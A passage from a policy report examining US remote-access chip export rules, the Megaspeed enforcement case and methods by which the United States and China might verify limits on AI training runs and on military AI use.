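BIS rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, times the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, according to National Law Review (2026). The rule applies when the combined TPP of all the chips is above 12 million, and 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s are enough to exceed that threshold. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company export more than twice as much without a licence, as a low-volume order.

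The limit applies to the combined use of all companies from the restricted countries at a data centre, so ten Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each would together exceed it.

The threshold is low for a cloud company but high for the image sorter. On the assumptions used earlier, 757 H100s could do the following without crossing the line:

| Job | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model for aerial images | A little over 2 minutes |
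| Train that model from scratch | About 8 months |
| Train a model with 10^26 operations | More than 10 years |

The rule could seriously slow a Chinese company that wanted to train a very large model on rented chips, but it would barely hinder an armed force that wanted a good image sorter. This fits the rule's purpose fairly well, because Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS wants to stop restricted companies from training advanced models on large volumes of chips.

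**Linked data centres.** A company could try to evade a threshold by renting 700 chips in each of five data centres. BIS therefore counts data centres together if they share resources and workloads as one system, even if the only links between them are digital. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to restricted customers from the rest. The five sites would probably count as linked if they worked together on one training run. But a chip seller that supplies only one of them may not know about the other four, so someone would have to compare the customer lists to find the link.

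**Customer checks.** The seller must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre won't or can't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This is stricter than the ordinary knowledge standard, because missing information can be enough to require a licence.

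The checks can also extend to a customer's own clients. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers rented computing used to train or supply models for restricted companies. A Singaporean firm with no Chinese owner could therefore cause a problem for the data centre it rents from by training a model for a client in Shanghai. BIS had already begun to rely on such checks in January, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required them to guard against unauthorised remote access.

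These duties let a small office reach many customers, because companies do most of the checking and officials review the companies. But sellers and data centres earn money from the customers they are supposed to turn away. Ownership checks also cover only the restricted group, which Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts at 22 countries.

A data centre can come to need a licence when the use of its chips changes, even if the chips don't move. Suppose a data centre in Norway lawfully buys 2,000 H100s to serve banks and hospitals, then a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. Those 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP, so the operator now needs a licence. The duty falls on whoever holds the chips, even an operator that had no part in importing them, and American-owned data centres abroad are not exempt.

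If the original sale needed no licence, the seller must have warned the Norwegian buyer that such a change would require one. The warning makes it harder for the operator to plead ignorance, but BIS would probably still have to learn of the change from an employee, a rival or the customer's own publicity.

Data centres that already supplied restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

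No licence is needed for computing used only to run or train a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks products for an online shop, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. This exception spares ordinary business, but it depends on what the chips compute, and hardware used for a recommender can later be used to train a language model. A report filed at the time of sale won't reveal that change, so an inspector would need workload records or some way to monitor the machines.

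The rule has a larger gap within the United States. National Law Review notes that the text covers only foreign data centres, because chips installed in the United States have not been exported. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Virginia without triggering the rule, though American officials can investigate a data centre there without another government's help.

### Doubts about legal authority

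BIS has well-established authority to block chip exports for a particular use, since it has done that with other goods for decades. Its authority is much less clear when a data centre that already has the chips takes on a new customer. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers to regulate rented computing. The House passed that bill in January, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law.

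The 90-day deadline is even weaker. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition a licence for an existing service would lift. If a court struck down the duties on data centres, the licence requirement for new chip sales might survive, because it rests on an older kind of power.

BIS also claims that some of this renting was already illegal. In October 2023, it restricted exports of advanced chips to other countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now says that this covered data centres where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power. National Law Review treats the claim as a surprise to an industry that had operated openly for years, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable.

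This matters for enforcement because BIS wants companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves. A company that did so would admit to a violation that a court might not recognise, so some will probably wait until that is clearer. Applying for a licence to continue an old service carries a similar risk, since the application would reveal the earlier rentals to BIS.

The rule's unusual origin adds to the uncertainty. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS will still have to handle the licence applications.

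### Who has been punished

There seems to be no public case of a government fining or prosecuting anyone for using a general-purpose AI model in forbidden weapons work. BIS never enforced the US control on closed weights, so that control could not have led to one. The June letter to Anthropic imposed a licence requirement, not a penalty for misuse. Investigations can stay secret for years, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove that nobody broke a rule. But it does mean that claims about how well governments can police the use of models or control exports of weights are largely untested.

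Chip controls have more of an enforcement record, and the best-known recent case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. American officials suspect that it also sent chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American agents and Singapore police inspected the company's sites, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

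The Commerce Department didn't put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* reports that six other companies in Southeast Asia joined the list the same day. Suppliers now need a licence to sell restricted American technology to any of the seven. Nobody has proved the alleged diversion of chips to China, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Raj notes in *Explained* that the department listed the companies because of the risk of diversion, which requires much less proof than a criminal conviction.

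The case shows the strengths and limits of controlling hardware. Investigators had a single large supplier with sales records, goods they could look for and a government in Singapore willing to help. They would have none of these if a contractor quietly gave an army a copy of the image sorter. Even with these advantages, the listing came more than two years after the start of 2024 and only affects future purchases.

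Some of that delay may have been political. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have held back the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. China's foreign ministry has since objected to the remote-access rule and threatened countermeasures. Hiring more inspectors wouldn't prevent political delays, which could affect controls on base models as much as controls on their use.

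The US government is also pressing other governments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules. This threat might persuade a small country to inspect its data centres more often, but it might also make its officials less willing to share what they find.

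## What each approach asks of international verification

An agreement between rival states needs verification, some way for each state to check that the other is keeping its word, because neither would help the other's investigators. The American investigators in the Megaspeed case would get no sales records or police help if they tried to find out what a Chinese artillery unit runs on its computers, and Chinese investigators would get no such help with the Pentagon's. Most verification methods work only if the inspected state lets the inspectors in.

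Negotiators would have to settle what each state declares, what inspectors see and which secrets they might learn. An upstream agreement, such as a limit on the size of training runs, mainly exposes data centres and the companies that use them to inspectors, while a downstream agreement, such as a ban on letting AI choose targets, exposes an army's software and the way it fights.

### Checking a limit on training runs

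Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of that size takes about 69 million GPU-hours, so a state that wanted to cheat would need roughly 16,000 H100s running for six months.

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four parts. They have to confirm that:

1. declared training runs took place as described;
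2. those runs kept to the agreed rules;
3. the declared data centres did no other large jobs;
4. no large data centres are missing from the declarations.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation of any of the first three kinds but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state would build a hidden data centre, and the scheme would have about a 20% chance of catching it.

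Verification starts with a list of large data centres, their owners and the number of AI chips in each. Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than what the chips compute, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But China would have another reason to object, because an honest count would show how many restricted American chips had reached the country, which would help Washington enforce its export controls.

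According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start checking such a list immediately. They would visit each site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Future chips might report their locations by answering signals from servers around the world. Neither the signal nor the reply can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 km from the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could answer from a different place.

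To find hidden data centres, inspectors could track chips from the factory to the scrapyard. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly moved 16,000 of them to an unlisted site. If inspectors asked to see 200 chips chosen at random, they would have a 96% chance of asking for at least one of the missing ones. This works only if each chip has an identity that is hard to fake and the country keeps good records of broken chips. Chips that were made before the agreement or never declared would be a problem.

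Next, inspectors have to check what the declared chips did. The developer would save copies of the model during training and declare the data and code it used. Inspectors could pick one copy, repeat a short stretch of the training from there on a computer that both sides trust, and see whether the result roughly matches the next copy. They would also compare the declared work with the time and electricity the data centre used. If a job that should take 20 days took 30, the developer would have to explain what the chips did for the extra 10 days.

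Scher and Thiergart describe a method that doesn't require inspectors to see any code. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers contain very little. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128 but restrict the connections between groups. The data centre could still serve customers but could not efficiently combine its chips for a large training run.

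The last step is to track where the weights go. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping them inside a well-guarded data centre and monitoring it closely. Baker and colleagues add that the developer could encrypt the weights so that only monitored chips could read them, which might let inspectors track even small uses of a leading model. Such tracking would be unusually valuable because most upstream checks cannot follow a model after training ends.

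### Six layers, and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers, three relying on hardware and three on people. Each layer could in principle do all four parts of the inspectors' job, so a second layer might catch a violation that the first missed. The table also includes two of the methods that Scher and Thiergart discuss.

| Method | Readiness | Cost | Main weakness |
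|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Many chips have some, but probably not secure enough | Possibly replacing millions of chips | A rival may have designed or made the chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment | Possibly one device per chip | Simpler taps see only part of the traffic |
| Power meters and other sensors | Unsolved technical problems | Up to one device per chip, plus secure computers for analysis | Small jobs fit within the margin of error |
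| Whistleblower programmes | Could start with little preparation | Relatively low | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Could start with little preparation | Relatively low | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Already in use | No estimate | Other states can't easily check the findings |
| Site inspections | Could start immediately | Physical access to data centres | Inspectors may not know about a hidden site |
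| Limits on connections between chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology | Physical access and continued monitoring | Still allows small training jobs |

The last two weaknesses follow from how the methods work. The other entries are assessments by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to report on themselves. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

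Separate devices avoid some of this trouble because both states can examine simple equipment built only for monitoring. One version would put a secure processor next to each AI chip, possibly in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test this version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. But they wrote that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, and funding has been small. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million of grants in 2024 for this family of devices, less than the price of 150 H100 chips.

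The methods that rely on people are readier because so many people work on training a leading model. Baker and colleagues counted 529 named contributors to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 500 people know about a forbidden training run and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. With a team of six, it is only 3%.

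These numbers are too optimistic in one respect. They depend on each person deciding independently, but a state planning to cheat would choose loyal staff and watch them all. The same security service could also coach people for interviews and mislead foreign spies, so the three human layers could fail at the same time. AI may also reduce the number of people needed, although someone still has to build and maintain the data centres.

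### What inspectors see and what they take away

Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, if no trustworthy meter exists, an inspector can be on site instead. This makes an early agreement more feasible, but the first agreements would have to be the most intrusive. Better equipment would later let each side prove the same things while revealing less.

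Much of the research is about limiting what inspectors learn. In the jointly secured clusters Baker and colleagues suggest, the inspecting state supplies the computers and ensures that they work as intended. The inspected state controls the room and everything that leaves it, and the inspectors leave with only a yes-or-no answer. Even if they could take out a megabyte of notes on each visit, they would need 140,000 visits to steal the image sorter's 140-gigabyte base model.

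Some of a developer's secrets, such as a good training method, might fit on a page. Inspectors could also plant a device that spies on a data centre or disables it. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, openly published device designs, physical scans of the devices and escorts for the inspectors. They are more worried about chips that block forbidden jobs, because a rival that controlled the permission system could switch off a country's AI. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce that danger.

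States would also have to choose who inspects. Gomes favours an international body with functions like the IAEA's. The inspected state might find such a body easier to trust, but Baker and colleagues note that it would take longer to set up and lack the intelligence services of a large state. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. A country without a strong intelligence service might rely on rival states to watch each other, as long as it believed they would share what they found.

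When the results are unclear, inspectors need options short of accusing a state of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, which can lead to closer inspection, a temporary shutdown of the chips in question or a partial penalty. A missing chip or an odd power reading will often have an innocent cause, so under a treaty without these early steps, a broken meter could cause a diplomatic crisis.

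### Checking a rule on military use

In November 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced something close to a downstream agreement. He said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives two versions of the rule from the same interview: that humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that both sides agree "no major military operation" should begin without a human.

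The difference matters for the image sorter. If the armed force connected it to guns that fire without an analyst's approval, it would clearly break the broader rule. It might not break the narrower one, because a few shells aimed at one building are hardly a major operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so an inspector would have no text to consult. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

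Suppose that the two states did write the broader rule down. To check it, an inspector would need at least four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would give a rival |
|---|---|---|
| The military software | Whether the sorter can send orders to the guns | How the targeting system works, and perhaps how to attack it |
| Training data | Whether the armed force trained the sorter to find weapons | What its cameras can see, and from where |
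| Test records | Whether people approved targets in trials | Which camouflage and decoys fool the sorter |
| Records of battlefield use | Whether a person approved each strike | Locations, tactics and the speed of decisions |

Armies have good reason to refuse all of this. If a rival learned that the sorter finds 95% of tanks in the open but only 40% under a certain kind of netting, it would buy the netting. Limiting inspectors to yes-or-no answers doesn't solve the problem, because a yes to "does this netting work?" would reveal the same weakness. Most of a base model's value is in a file far too large to leak through a narrow channel, whereas a military system's most valuable secret may be a single fact. States could restrict which questions inspectors may ask, but inspectors would find it hard to check a rule on use with only harmless questions.

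Even inspectors with full access might not be able to tell which software an army uses, because the army could show them a version that waits for approval, then install a different one after they leave. The replay methods used for hosted models could confirm which version produced a recorded answer, but only if the records were complete.

Accurate records can also mislead. Suppose they show that an officer approved each of 1,000 strikes, taking three seconds on average. The army could claim it kept the rule because someone pressed the button every time. But whether three seconds counts as a human decision depends on what the officer already knew, which records of button presses won't show.

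Weapons reviews should contain much of the evidence an inspector would want, but states don't have to publish them. A state could show a rival a summary of its review procedure without revealing tactics. This would be a useful courtesy, but the summary would prove only that the procedure exists.

### Limits on military training data

A treaty could also restrict what goes into a military model. Baker and colleagues list limits on "frontier models specialized for military purposes" among the rules their scheme might cover. They define frontier models as those trained with large amounts of computing. They suggest that a state could specify such limits in terms of training data, for example by restricting training on data about weapons. They add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

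That qualification excludes the image sorter. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for work that takes thousands of chips several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months provide about 2.9 million GPU-hours, roughly 100,000 times the 29 GPU-hours needed to fine-tune the sorter. No plausible declaration threshold would include a job that small.

As with hosted requests, the fine-tuning job could fall within the margin of error. A data centre with 2,000 chips provides 1.44 million GPU-hours a month, so even if its records balance to within 1%, the unexplained part could hide almost 500 such jobs. Limits on the connections between chips wouldn't stop the job either, because one group of 128 chips could finish it in about 14 minutes. An armed force could also avoid the declared data centres by using eight chips of its own. If those eight were missing from a national stock of a million,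 inspectors would have to check more than 300,000 chips to have a good chance of noticing.

The armed force might instead slip its military pictures into the training data of a large declared model. The force's fine-tuning set has 100 million tokens, less than one 100,000th of the 15 trillion used to train the base model. Baker and colleagues include in their scope checking a rule about 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the latter with very little computation.

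The scheme would cover the base model's original training because it took about 4.4 million GPU-hours. Inspectors could confirm how the developer trained the model and test what it could do. If the weights were already public when the treaty came into force, inspectors would be checking the next model while the armed force kept using this one.

A data rule makes more sense for very large military systems. A state might train a huge model on years of classified battle reports, or use thousands of chips to analyse an entire country's intercepted phone calls. Either project would be big enough that the state would have to declare it, and inspectors could run agreed tests on the data. But these are among the projects a state would least want a rival to examine.

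### Who has a capability, and what it is for

The main argument for verifying upstream rules is that inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than a small team working with a model file. The usual objection is that inspectors could establish that a state has trained a powerful model, but not what the model is for, which is what they need to know. The same training run might be for a hospital service or for an army.

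Knowing which states have trained powerful models is useful even if it doesn't reveal what they intend to do with them. Nuclear arms treaties have mostly counted warheads, missiles and aircraft, and left each side to judge the other's intentions. Fissile-material accounting likewise shows how much material a country has before anyone proves that it wants a bomb. If only a few states could train a model capable of breaking into well-defended networks, knowing which ones had done so would help everyone else prepare.

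This reasoning depends on the capability being rare. Dozens of armed forces could download a model and train it to find vehicles, so neighbours who confirmed that one of them had done so would learn little they couldn't have guessed. They would want to know whether it had connected the model to guns and under what orders, and counting chips can't show that. The objection is therefore decisive for the image sorter, but much weaker for a cyberattack model that only the largest training runs can produce.

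The value of an upstream agreement would decline as the capability it restricts became cheaper to produce. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can hold back a particular capability forever and say that defences will eventually be necessary. They see verification mainly as a way to monitor the strongest models while others prepare for them. States could gain more time by limiting chip production, but this would heavily burden everyone who uses chips for other purposes.

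Better verification could also allow narrower upstream controls. Baker and colleagues point out that current US chip controls block sales to harmless customers as well as military ones. If buyers could prove what they did with large numbers of chips, the United States could sell to more of them. The offer of more chips might persuade China to accept inspections it would otherwise regard as spying, but China would need to believe the sales would continue.

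### Whistleblowers, interviews and voluntary reports

Supporters of downstream rules can reply that states don't need to inspect every computer if enough insiders would report violations. Soldiers and contractors sometimes reveal illegal conduct, and a large surveillance programme involves many of them. Protection from punishment and a safe way to contact inspectors would make such reports more likely.

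The reply is weaker for the image sorter because half a dozen people could build it in secret, which is why Baker and colleagues think that methods relying on people are unlikely to work well for small-scale uses. A soldier who told a foreign inspector about a targeting system could also face prosecution for treason, and an army would probably order its engineers not to answer the important questions in interviews. A defector or a captured computer might reveal more than any agreed interview, but no treaty can depend on either.

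States could instead exchange reports on their rules for human approval, the kinds of AI they use in targeting and any serious accidents. Other states couldn't confirm most of this, but they could compare it with what their own intelligence services knew. A false statement would also be a political risk for the government that made it.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. It bans a weapon that a small group can develop with ordinary laboratory equipment, and it has no inspection system. In 1987, its parties began exchanging annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories. The Soviet Union took part while running a huge secret weapons programme. Such reports can reduce suspicion between states that comply, but they do little to expose a state that cheats.

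Declarations that can't be fully verified may still be worth having for military AI, where states could also harm each other by mistake. If one army told another that its surveillance drones can identify targets but can't fire, that might prevent a panicked response even if the other army didn't fully believe it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have talked about AI risks since 2023, with long interruptions. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". But that November, both sides agreed to keep AI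 out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Interest revived in 2026 after Anthropic developed Claude Mythos. In September, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House plans to hold a meeting by November. Both governments' official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions limits on AI or inspections.

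Bessent was more specific shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Shared tests could eventually support verification, because inspectors need to agree on what to measure. Britain's AI Security Institute has already tried confidential tests on protected hardware with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group. The participants in that trial were cooperating, whereas a rival state would try much harder to defeat the hardware's protections.

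China's public account of the Shenzhen meeting was more general than Bessent's. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but that passage doesn't mention military decisions. The leaders may have said more in private. But if China doesn't publicly confirm the military understanding, the United States will struggle to accuse China of breaking it.

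Neither government appears to have publicly proposed a way to verify any of these understandings. Five days after the meeting, however, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) used lessons from past cooperation to examine how the two countries might check shared safety commitments and what the limits are.

American politics makes inspections difficult too. VOA quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and foreign inspectors in American data centres would clearly invite that objection. Upstream cooperation is also developing without China. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. That could help them find hidden chips, but China's foreign ministry objected to such exclusive groups.

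Even the US-China incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, and senior officials were still contacting each other directly. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first need to make its own major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents to pass on, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows, though he saw value in dialogue for building confidence.

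The channel would be useful for accidents that neither government wants, and they could set it up without allowing data centre inspections. But neither would learn through it that the other's army was using an image sorter to choose targets if the sorter was working as intended, because the army would have no accident to report.
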